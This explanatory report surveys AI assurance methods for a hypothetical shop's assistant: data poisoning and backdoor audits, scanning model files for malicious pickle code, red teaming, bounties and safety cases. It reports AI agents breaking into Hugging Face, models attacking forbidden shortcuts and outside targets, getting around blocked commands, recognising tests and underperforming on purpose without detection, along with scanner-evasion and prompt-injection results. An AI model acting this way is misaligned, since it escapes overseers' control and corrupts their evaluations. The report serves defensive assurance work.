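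Tracing works backwards from a bad output to the training data behind it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a tool that does this for code. In The Stack v2, an open dataset of code, every file has a permanent identifier that leads to its original project and its edit history, which shows who wrote it. If the shop's assistant gave a customer a strange reply, the shop could search its transcripts for the same wording and then examine everything else from the supplier of the matching transcripts.

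This helps only after somebody has seen the bad output, and only if the model repeats its training text fairly closely. An agent that quietly pays a refund leaves no distinctive wording to search for.

Auditors can also look for a backdoor in the trained model, for example with the fine-tuning test that worked on all five of Kane and colleagues' models. The filtering and fine-tuning tests targeted different poisons, so their results don't show which approach is better.

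Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Having a person approve the shop's refunds would limit the damage from a poisoned transcript or a fraudulent email.

### What outsiders can check when the data is secret

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the origins of most large models' training data as poorly documented. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission adopted in July 2025. Outsiders can use the summary to learn what kinds of sources a developer used, but not to search for poisoned documents.

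Lawsuits can force developers to disclose more. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversation logs with identifying details removed. The logs record how people used the product, so they are at best indirect evidence of what was in the training data.

An outsider with a model's weights can test whether the model was trained on a particular dataset. *idSCD* (2026) does this by analysing the model's internals, and its experiments cover 27 training configurations on emotion, native-language and medical text. The paper recommends treating the results as statistical evidence, not proof. Even a correct result would not show whether anyone had tampered with the dataset.

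Cryptography might let developers prove that they trained a model only on the datasets they declared. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, in this case the training data. The proof would still be valid if a declared dataset contained poisoned data, so somebody trustworthy would still have to inspect the datasets.

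### Why bounty hunters rarely report poisoned data

Piao and colleagues found that most of the bounty policies that mention data poisoning accept reports of it. But a hunter who chats with the shop's assistant can't see the transcripts or any sign of the trigger. If the hunter happened to type the trigger, any strange reply would look like an ordinary error, which most policies exclude.

Hunters could instead look for ways to poison the data. Suppose a hunter notices that the shop collects text from a forum where anyone can post. To prove that this matters, the hunter would have to plant harmful text in the shop's real training data and wait for the next training run, and few companies would want to encourage that. An access flaw, such as a storage folder that lets strangers overwrite the transcripts, is much easier to demonstrate. Engineers can restrict access to the folder the same day,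 but they would still have to find out whether anyone had already tampered with it.

The shop could publish its transcripts so that outsiders can search them for poisoned data, but the transcripts contain customers' private conversations. It could instead give a few vetted researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, though this would be closer to a commissioned audit than to an open bounty.

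Outsiders could audit LAION-5B only because it was public. Even so, an open bounty would have been a bad way to find the abuse images, because it would have encouraged strangers to look for material they could not legally view. LAION learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, and complained that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. A vulnerability disclosure policy can reduce such delays by telling researchers whom to contact, but only if they follow it.

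## Scanning model files for unsafe code

Model scanning inspects a model file for unsafe code before anyone loads it. The hidden code in the shop's model file runs when the shop loads the model. The red team, the stress testers and the auditors all examined an assistant that was already running, so the code could already have done damage by the time they started.

### Why loading a model can run code

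In a computer's memory, a model is a set of connected objects, such as grids of weights, layers and settings. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Pickle, a module that comes with the programming language Python, saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When somebody loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order, for example by creating a list, filling it with numbers and attaching it to a layer.

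Complicated objects need more than this, so pickle also has instructions for importing a Python function by name and calling it. A developer might use them to call a function that reads the weights from another file. But an attacker can make the file call a function that deletes files or passes commands to the operating system. The function runs as soon as someone loads the model, with that person's permissions, and the model may work normally afterwards. Security researchers have warned publicly about untrusted pickle files since 2011.

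SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only data, with no instructions to run. Each file has a header that describes the grids of weights, followed by the weights themselves. However, the user needs separate software that can assemble the model.

Some formats are harder to classify as safe or unsafe, because a file that stores a model as data can still run an attacker's code if the program that reads it has flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that can describe a whole model in a plain-text data format. Each flaw let an attacker run code on the computer of someone who loaded a model. Four arose because the libraries turned the description into working Python objects without checking it strictly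 enough. The developers have since fixed all six.

### How many models still use pickle

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the formats of popular models on Hugging Face, where each model has a repository, or shared folder, for its files. In March 2025, 16,661 repositories had at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Many of these also offered a SafeTensors version, but the repositories with only pickle models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

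A newer count in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much lower, with pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. It covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier figure includes models that people had been downloading for years. Most likely, developers of new models have largely moved away from pickle, while old pickle files stay in use.

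Many leading language models now come in SafeTensors by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025). This doesn't fully protect companies that download versions fine-tuned by others. Kellas and colleagues found such versions of Llama 4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and test runs

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and the similar tool ModelScan read a file's instructions without running them. They work mainly from a list of forbidden functions and flag any file that refers to one. Scanning a typical file takes seconds at most. The scanners miss malicious files that rely on unlisted functions, and they can flag harmless files because many functions have both good and bad uses.

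PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, now has a restricted loader that blocks any function that isn't on a short list of permitted ones. An attacker would have to do harm using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues had not seen anyone do this, but they could not rule it out. Some harmless models need other functions and won't load, so the developers of some libraries switch the restriction off. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to solve this by analysing each library's source code to work out a separate list for its models.

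Other tools run the file in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduced ModelShield, which loads a model in a restricted process, gives it made-up input and records its system calls. These are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, contact another computer or start a new program. ModelShield compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is opening a file of login details, reading it, and sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

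The main advantage of a test run is that an attacker can disguise the instructions in a file more easily than their effects. But a test run reveals only what happens during the test, so it may miss code that waits for a certain date or input.

### A comparison on 336 files

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle files to test PickleBall. Ali and Case later used the same files to test ModelShield and several other tools. The figures for PyTorch's loader and for ModelTracer, an older tool that also watches system calls, come from Kellas and colleagues.

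| Tool | Main method | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and known vulnerabilities | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Test run | 44 | 0 |
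| ModelShield | Test run | 47 | 0 |

A false alarm from either of the two loaders would stop a harmless model from loading. One common function, which looks up part of an object, caused all 16 of PickleScan's false alarms and the same 16 from ModelScan. A tool can stop every malicious file by flagging everything, as DynaHug, another tool in the comparison, did with all 336 files.

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, which looks terrible until one sees what they contained:

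- Twenty-three ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of them only printed some text.
- Five needed software that was missing from the test computer. ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case installed it.
- Four worked only on Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux.
- Four failed because of mistakes in the code or missing files.
- One was harmless and had the wrong label. Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about it independently.

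Excluding the harmless file, the 23 that did nothing harmful and the four that failed, 56 files remain. ModelShield caught 47 of these (84%) at first and 52 (93%) after the installation. Whether this is the fairer measure depends on what the user wants to know. A file that prints a greeting when it loads won't hurt anyone, but somebody has put code in it that doesn't belong there, and the shop would surely prefer not to use it. Static scanners, which read files without running them, are better at finding such code.

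Ali and Case say that none of ModelShield's 37 misses was a classification error, because the tool flagged every malicious pattern it recorded. That distinction is useful for someone improving the tool, but a Windows user would still have loaded four working attacks after a clean result.

Both research teams tested their own tools, though Ali and Case used files that someone else had chosen, and they reported their misses in detail. They correctly describe ModelShield as the only tool they evaluated that raised no false alarms, but they did not rerun ModelTracer, which also raised none on the same files and caught only three fewer malicious ones.

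### What ModelShield found on Hugging Face

Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 Hugging Face models that people had uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones. It found none among 40,000 models on two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle. They then ran the static scanners on the 41:

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 41 |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) |
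| Fickling | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) |

Hugging Face's malware scanner had fully flagged only six of them at the time. When Ali and Case checked in September, 29 were still available.

ModelShield necessarily scores 100% on this list, because the list contains only files that it found. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every alarm by hand. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. If the rest were malicious at the same rate, the full set of 105,000 models would contain about 84 malicious ones, twice as many as ModelShield found.

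Most of the 41 look like demonstrations by researchers. Of the 40 whose names appear in full in the paper, 33 have "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in the name, and most had no downloads. PickleScan's 56% is hard to interpret because people who upload a file to show that a scanner can fail will choose one that the scanner misses. PickleScan may do better against ordinary criminals, and the 94% it achieved on the test files could be closer to its detection rate for attackers who take no special care to evade it.

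Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield flagged it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it away. They kept scanning until 19 August, found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164, and again classed two as real malware.

A careful attacker can check a file against the free scanners before uploading it. Researchers have published ways to disguise malicious files, and Ali and Case tested 29 variants. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18, ModelAudit 19 and ModelShield all 29. The test suited ModelShield because the samples did something visible when they ran, unlike many of the files it had missed earlier.

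### Thousands of false alarms for every few dozen attacks

PickleScan's 16 false alarms on 252 harmless files amount to a rate of 6.3%. That seems tolerable, but nearly all the files on a public site are harmless. If the 105,000 models resembled the test files, the expected number of false alarms would be:

16/252 × 105,000 ≈ 6,700

PickleScan would catch 23 of the 41 known malicious models, with about 290 false alarms for each one. Checking those false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 550 hours.

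The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because all the test files were pickles, while many models on the site use formats that PickleScan is unlikely to flag. The hand-checked sample gives a better estimate. The static scanners together raised 557 false alarms on its 10,000 models, which would be about 5,800 on the full set, so 5,800 is an approximate upper limit for PickleScan alone. Even so, the sample had about 70 false alarms for each of the eight malicious models.

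Other samples could give worse results. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 697 harmless files from recent popular repositories, and it flagged 25.4% of them. These files may be unusual, because Hugging Face had no scan result for most of them. Hugging Face had results for 8,859 other pickle files in those repositories and had labelled 21 of them unsafe, but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in those 21.

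Raising no false alarms on 252 files proves little about a scanner. ModelTracer raised none on them, but when its developers used it on Hugging Face models, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, according to Ali and Case. ModelShield also raised none in 252 files, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or more than 1,200 false alarms in 105,000 files.

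Qin and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by looking at how a file uses a suspicious function. Their scanner, DITTO, works through the pickle instructions without calling any dangerous function, then asks a language model whether the calls make sense as part of rebuilding a model. On their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 105,000 similar files would still produce about 700 false alarms, which a small team could check.

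### When no scanner can read the file

A scanner can also fail by returning a reassuring result for a file it can't interpret. Digregorio and colleagues asked Hugging Face for permission to upload working attacks that used the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. They did this several weeks after the flaws became public, which gave the scanner companies time to respond.

None of the scanners supported the Skops format. For the two attack files in that format, one scanner reported "No issue" and another reported "not a model". Hugging Face shows the most severe result from its scanners, and since none had flagged a problem, it labelled both files "Safe". A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate.

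Showing the most severe result helped elsewhere. Only one scanner detected one of the Keras attacks, but that was enough for Hugging Face to correctly label it unsafe. The same rule also meant that any scanner's false alarm determined the label, so two harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

These tests are from 2025, and the scanners may support more formats now. People seem to trust the labels. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in scanning.

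Models in data-only formats need scanning too. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a data format commonly used to run language models on personal computers, and they had 2,428 downloads in total. Five models are a tiny share of the site, and downloads don't show how many computers were infected, but a scanner that checks only pickle files would have missed all five.

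Sometimes the malware is in a separate script rather than the model file. In May 2026, attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a fake repository and told users to run a script to start the model. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number.

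### Scanning the shop's model

Suppose the shop's model came as a pickle file. PickleScan would probably detect an ordinary attack but might miss a carefully disguised one. The shop could run several static scanners and then ModelShield, which takes about 12 seconds for a typical model. It should run ModelShield on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data, because the test executes the file's code. In 19 of the 41 cases on Hugging Face, the harmful behaviour began only when ModelShield used the model, so the test should continue after the file loads.

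Unsafe files are rare enough that a large site gets overwhelmed by false alarms, but this is much less of a problem for the shop, which downloads only a few models a year. It can choose another copy whenever a scan raises an alarm. After several false alarms, though, somebody may get used to dismissing them.

Better still, the shop could avoid relying on a scanner. If the publisher offers a SafeTensors version, the shop can use that and delete the pickle file. Otherwise, it can use PyTorch's restricted loader, which stopped all 84 malicious files. The loader also rejected 95 harmless models, all from four of the 16 libraries in the test. Those four handle tasks such as recognising objects in pictures and processing speech. The loader accepted every harmless model from the other 12 libraries, so there is a good chance it would load the shop's language model too. If the file contained hidden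 code, the loader would most likely show an error message instead of running it.

The shop should also scan everything else in the download and read any script before running it. A bounty hunter is unlikely to do this for the shop, because customers don't know which open-weight model the assistant uses, and a faulty file is as much the publisher's problem as the shop's.

### A clean file can hold a bad model

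If the shop saved its fine-tuned assistant in SafeTensors, every scanner could correctly report that the file contains no code. The trigger phrase would still work and refunds would still depend on postcodes, because both behaviours are in the weights. The scanners can't distinguish a poisoned model's weights from those of any other model.

Peterson (2025), in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, makes this distinction between a file and the behaviour of the model inside it. She works in marketing for a company that sells AI security products, and she is too generous when she describes scanning as giving a definitive answer. A static scanner usually gives the same answer every time, but the comparisons show that the answer can be wrong.

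### What signatures and bills of materials add

The shop can also use a digital signature to check that the file is the one the publisher released, which a scan can't show. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing system Sigstore also links each signature to a verified identity and records it in a public log. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, one signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder.

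As with the transcripts, a signature doesn't protect users if the file was already malicious when the publisher signed it. A signature would have helped victims of the fake Privacy Filter only if OpenAI had provided one and they had checked for it.

The signature also has to cover the complete release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only the weights, which leaves an attacker free to alter the templates and configuration files. This would allow the template attack that MITRE added to ATLAS in July. If the signature covers every file, however, every later change requires a new one, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Once the shop has fine-tuned the model, for example, the publisher's signature no longer matches, and the shop has to sign the result itself.

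Some large publishers have started signing their models. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but a signature protects users only if it is checked, and they mostly still have to set up the checking themselves.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their origins. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that AI systems need extra entries for models and datasets, and two common standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for them. Adoption is still limited, and according to *AIBoMGen* (2026), only about half of the respondents in one survey were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software.

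An automatically generated list can also be incomplete. The tool used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) fills in its entries from public information in a model's repository, so it can't list the training data that most developers never declare.

The shop can write a fuller list for its own assistant, with the exact version and hash of the downloaded model, the broker's transcripts, the scraped websites and the software libraries. If somebody later reports that a model file is malicious or that a website hosted poisoned text, the shop can search the list and find out within minutes whether it used that file or website. The list won't detect any of the six planted flaws.

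## Combining the methods into layered assurance

No single method would find all six flaws in the shop's assistant, since a file scanner can't check its conversations and bounty hunters don't have access to its files. Layered assurance means combining methods that miss different flaws, so that one may find what another missed.

Defence in depth is a related idea about safeguards in a system, such as isolation, limited permissions and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safeguards arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. The shop needs safeguards as well as testing because they limit the damage from flaws that nobody found.

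### When to run each test

The threat model comes first because it determines what the other methods look for, and the shop can write it from documents alone. The shop should scan the model file before loading it. It should also check the transcripts before training on them, because removing the effect of a poisoned transcript afterwards may mean retraining the model.

The explainability audit should be the first test of the trained assistant. If it shows that refunds depend on postcodes, the shop may have to retrain the model, and any earlier stress test results would no longer apply. The main red team exercise comes last because it needs the complete assistant, with its tools and filters. But the shop should also spend a day attacking an early prototype, because a red team that first sees the product a week before launch can't easily persuade anyone to redesign it.

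The shop opens the bounty at launch, after fixing what the other methods found. Otherwise it would pay outsiders for flaws it could have found more cheaply, and customers would run into the same flaws. From launch on, the shop should also monitor payments and grade a random sample of conversations.

A firm with two employees can't do all this. It should start with permissions, because removing the agent's ability to issue refunds takes almost no effort and protects against attacks that nobody has tested for. Next it could choose a SafeTensors file, drop any scraped text that strangers could have edited, and spend an afternoon sending the assistant misspelt questions and malicious emails. It should probably publish a vulnerability disclosure policy instead of a bounty, since two people would struggle to handle a queue of AI-assisted reports.

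A company that trains its own frontier model has to start testing earlier, and test the model's isolation before the product, because the model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. Once people are using the model, it relies more on the model's own training and on controls in the product. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

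### Which method would find which flaw

The table gives estimates of how likely each method is to detect each planted flaw. Estimates marked "M" are based on measurements of similar flaws, and the others are based on reasoning about what each method can observe.

| Planted flaw | File scan | Data audit | Explainability audit | Stress test | Red team | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the model file | Likely (M) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
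| Trigger phrase from poisoned documents | Unlikely | Possible | Possible (M) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Refunds that lean on postcode | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Errors on misspelt or very long input | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely (M) | Possible | Unlikely |
| Email that makes the agent pay | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely (M) | Possible |
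| Account that reads others' chats | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Only four of the 36 estimates are based on measurements, although many of the "unlikely" ones are reliable because they follow from what a method can access. The measured estimates also have limits. PickleScan did much better on test files than on the malicious models from Hugging Face, and none of the five models that Kane and colleagues exposed by fine-tuning had a secret trigger phrase. The closest measurement for the postcode bias is the audit of clinical models, but those models took a fixed list of inputs, while the shop's assistant reads free text.

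Part of the evidence on email attacks comes from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red teaming tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tried 1,810 known prompt injections on Astra with its safeguards on. An attack had an estimated 8.5% chance of working within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attacks still get through to one of the best-defended models, a red team has a good chance of getting one through to the shop's model.

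No method is likely to find the trigger phrase. If the data audit and the fine-tuning test each had an independent 30% chance of finding it, both would miss it 49% of the time. This is one more reason to have a person approve refunds.

### From a bounty report to a permanent test

Suppose a bounty hunter opens two accounts at the shop and notices that each chat has a number in its web address. She signs in to the first account, changes the number in the address to that of a chat from the second, and the page displays that chat. She has looked only at her own data, so she has stayed within the usual rules.

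A triager repeats her steps with two test accounts and rates the flaw as severe. Engineers then make the server check who owns a chat before displaying it. They also search the logs for accounts that opened other people's chats, because the fix doesn't help customers whose chats someone has already read.

Next, the engineers write an automated test that signs in as one customer and requests another's chat through the web page, the phone app and the export function. They first run it on the unrepaired version, where it should fail. If it passes, it doesn't detect the flaw and they have to rewrite it. Once the test detects the flaw, they run it before every release.

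Finally, the analysts add to the threat model that a customer could get someone else's records by changing an identifier. They word the entry broadly so that it covers more than chats. It might lead them to ask whether the assistant's order search has the same fault, and one paid report could then lead them to several flaws.

Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to turn into permanent tests, but OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that employees saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused their access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in use, but the company changed several things at once, so the tests may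 account for only part of the improvement.

A permanent test can also become less useful if developers keep training a model to pass it, because the score may rise without the model getting safer in general. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

### Several methods on one release: GPT-6 Astra

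OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after tests by its own staff and by outside organisations. The system card includes these results:

| Testers | What they tested | Result | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security experts | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Working attacks on both | Evidence for OpenAI's highest cyber risk rating |
| Irregular, a security lab | 226 challenges using real software and hardware | 86 solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside evidence of a large increase in ability |
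| OpenAI's red team | Jailbreaks, with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' rules | New jailbreaks | Flaws to fix |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks, with feedback on what the safeguards blocked | None that met the severity criteria | Some evidence that the safeguards resist skilled outsiders |
| UK AISI | Whether the model attacks systems outside its task | Attacks in some simulated runs | A counterexample to OpenAI's own result |

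The result in the first row probably influenced the release most. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, the model can attack many well-protected systems without human help. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. The Critical rating led to stricter isolation and monitoring inside the company. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, but with stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. It is widening access to the model's advanced defensive capabilities in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations.

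Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On that evidence alone, OpenAI might have given Astra a lower rating, so it helped to have results from OpenAI's experts too. The two results may differ because those experts let the model run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened".

The last row of the table is the best example of one test correcting another. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in a nearby system that the models weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted systems.

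UK AISI then built a different simulation, in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

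These results suggest stating an agent's limits explicitly, which takes little effort, and also checking what the agent does. OpenAI extended its monitoring to nearly all external use of Astra with tools. The monitor can pause many conversations when it detects serious misbehaviour, but it runs alongside the agent, so some harm may occur before the monitor reacts.

### Why layers fail together

One common cause is a shared threat model, since every team that uses it inherits its gaps. The shop could have two people write separate threat models and merge them. Merging helped a little when an AI tool drafted the threat models.

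Testers can also share the same limits on access. The four private firms that tested Astra could see which safeguard had blocked a request, but not the model's reasoning or the safeguards' rules. OpenAI's own team could see both and found new jailbreaks. The comparison is imperfect because one part of the internal search alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and the internal jailbreaks may not have met the severity criteria set for the firms. Still, OpenAI would probably learn more by giving one firm deeper access than by hiring a fifth on the same terms.

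Tests also share a weakness when the same AI judge grades them. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful replies, always of the same kind, such as bad advice in a polite tone. If the shop uses it for the stress test, the red team and the monitoring, all three will miss those replies. If a second judge independently missed 20%, only 4% would get past both.

Judges need testing too. OpenAI found that the public grader for one hacking benchmark couldn't accurately identify the cause of a flaw, which capped the scores models could get. OpenAI therefore added an agent to investigate each attempt. A company could adapt Yoo's experiment by giving its judge evidence from the wrong case to check whether the judge detects the mismatch. More evidence doesn't necessarily help. When Yoo's report writer had both the policy passage's key points and evidence from a model's internals, reviewers found its reports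 slightly more useful, but the writer misused evidence more in all 60 cases.

A model that recognises tests can undermine several layers at once. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

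OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' real work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, while the rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes the improvement more credible, but the filter would miss cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

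Monitoring may share this weakness, because OpenAI's monitors also read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when Astra was told to do badly on tests, it could do so without being detected. Monitors that look at actions would probably still catch highly destructive behaviour, but deliberately poor work looks much like an honest mistake.

Finally, a product can change after every layer of testing is complete. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about always-on agents that run on the model. The shop should decide in advance which changes require new tests. For example, a new tool should require more red teaming, and a new batch of transcripts should require another data audit.

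The tests also change. In the first version of OpenAI's test of whether models respect a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, but in a slightly updated version of the test it did so in 7.3%. A company that compares results over time should rerun the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did.

Developers can also try to make safeguards fail independently. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that screen its conversations, to "decorrelate" them. Separate training helps less if the model and the classifiers learn from similar examples of harm.

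### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A company with six sets of test results still has to decide whether to launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To build one, a company starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

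The shop might claim that malicious emails will cost it less than $500 a month. Its threat model estimates a loss of $1,600 a month, based on 1,000 such emails. Employees who approve refunds would have to stop about 69% of the fraudulent ones to bring the loss below $500.

To test this, the shop slips 50 simulated fraudulent refunds into the approval queue, and the employees reject 45. The true rejection rate could be as low as 78% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), which would mean a loss of about $350 a month. The evidence therefore supports the claim only if the number of emails stays the same. At 2,000 emails a month, the loss could be about $700. By writing the argument down, the shop learns that it has to count malicious emails after launch, which it would not have learned from any of its test reports.

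OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI's new abilities emerge in complex ways, making it harder to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

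The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since training against it could teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, so investigators can trust the records after an incident.

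The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is better than leaving the decision to the product team, but neither group is independent of OpenAI.

### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

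Outside auditors could check a company's argument, but only if they get enough access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as narrow. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

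Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from access to a model's internals, more queries, and a larger program to analyse the results. They trained many such programs, each with a different mix of these resources, and tested them on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the analysing program was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the outputs. To measure its postcode bias, the shop should rerun more requests before it pays anyone to study the model's internals.

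The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to the model's internal activity helped substantially, because a response to a different input no longer matched the query.

In the third task, the programs had to recognise lies by four language models. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 50%. With 3,000 conversations but no internal activity, the programs scored 90%. With only 100 conversations and one layer of internal activity, they scored 92%, and they scored 98% with 3,000 conversations and that layer. Deeper layers added very little on average.

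However, even with full access, the average fell from 99% to 67% on kinds of lie that the programs had not seen in training. A company that validates a lie detector on its own examples could therefore trust it far too much. The first two tasks used small classifiers with artificial data, so their exact figures won't carry over to frontier models. But the general lesson probably applies to those models too: an auditor should choose the question first and then negotiate for the resources needed to answer it.

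### Sharing reports between companies

A flaw in one company's model often affects others, but outsiders usually have to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while MITRE's form for ATLAS had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know which system to use, or that some existed.

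Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. It has six required fields and further questions that depend on the kind of flaw. The reporter can send one machine-readable report to several developers and incident databases. Unlike most bounties, the form covers any kind of AI flaw.

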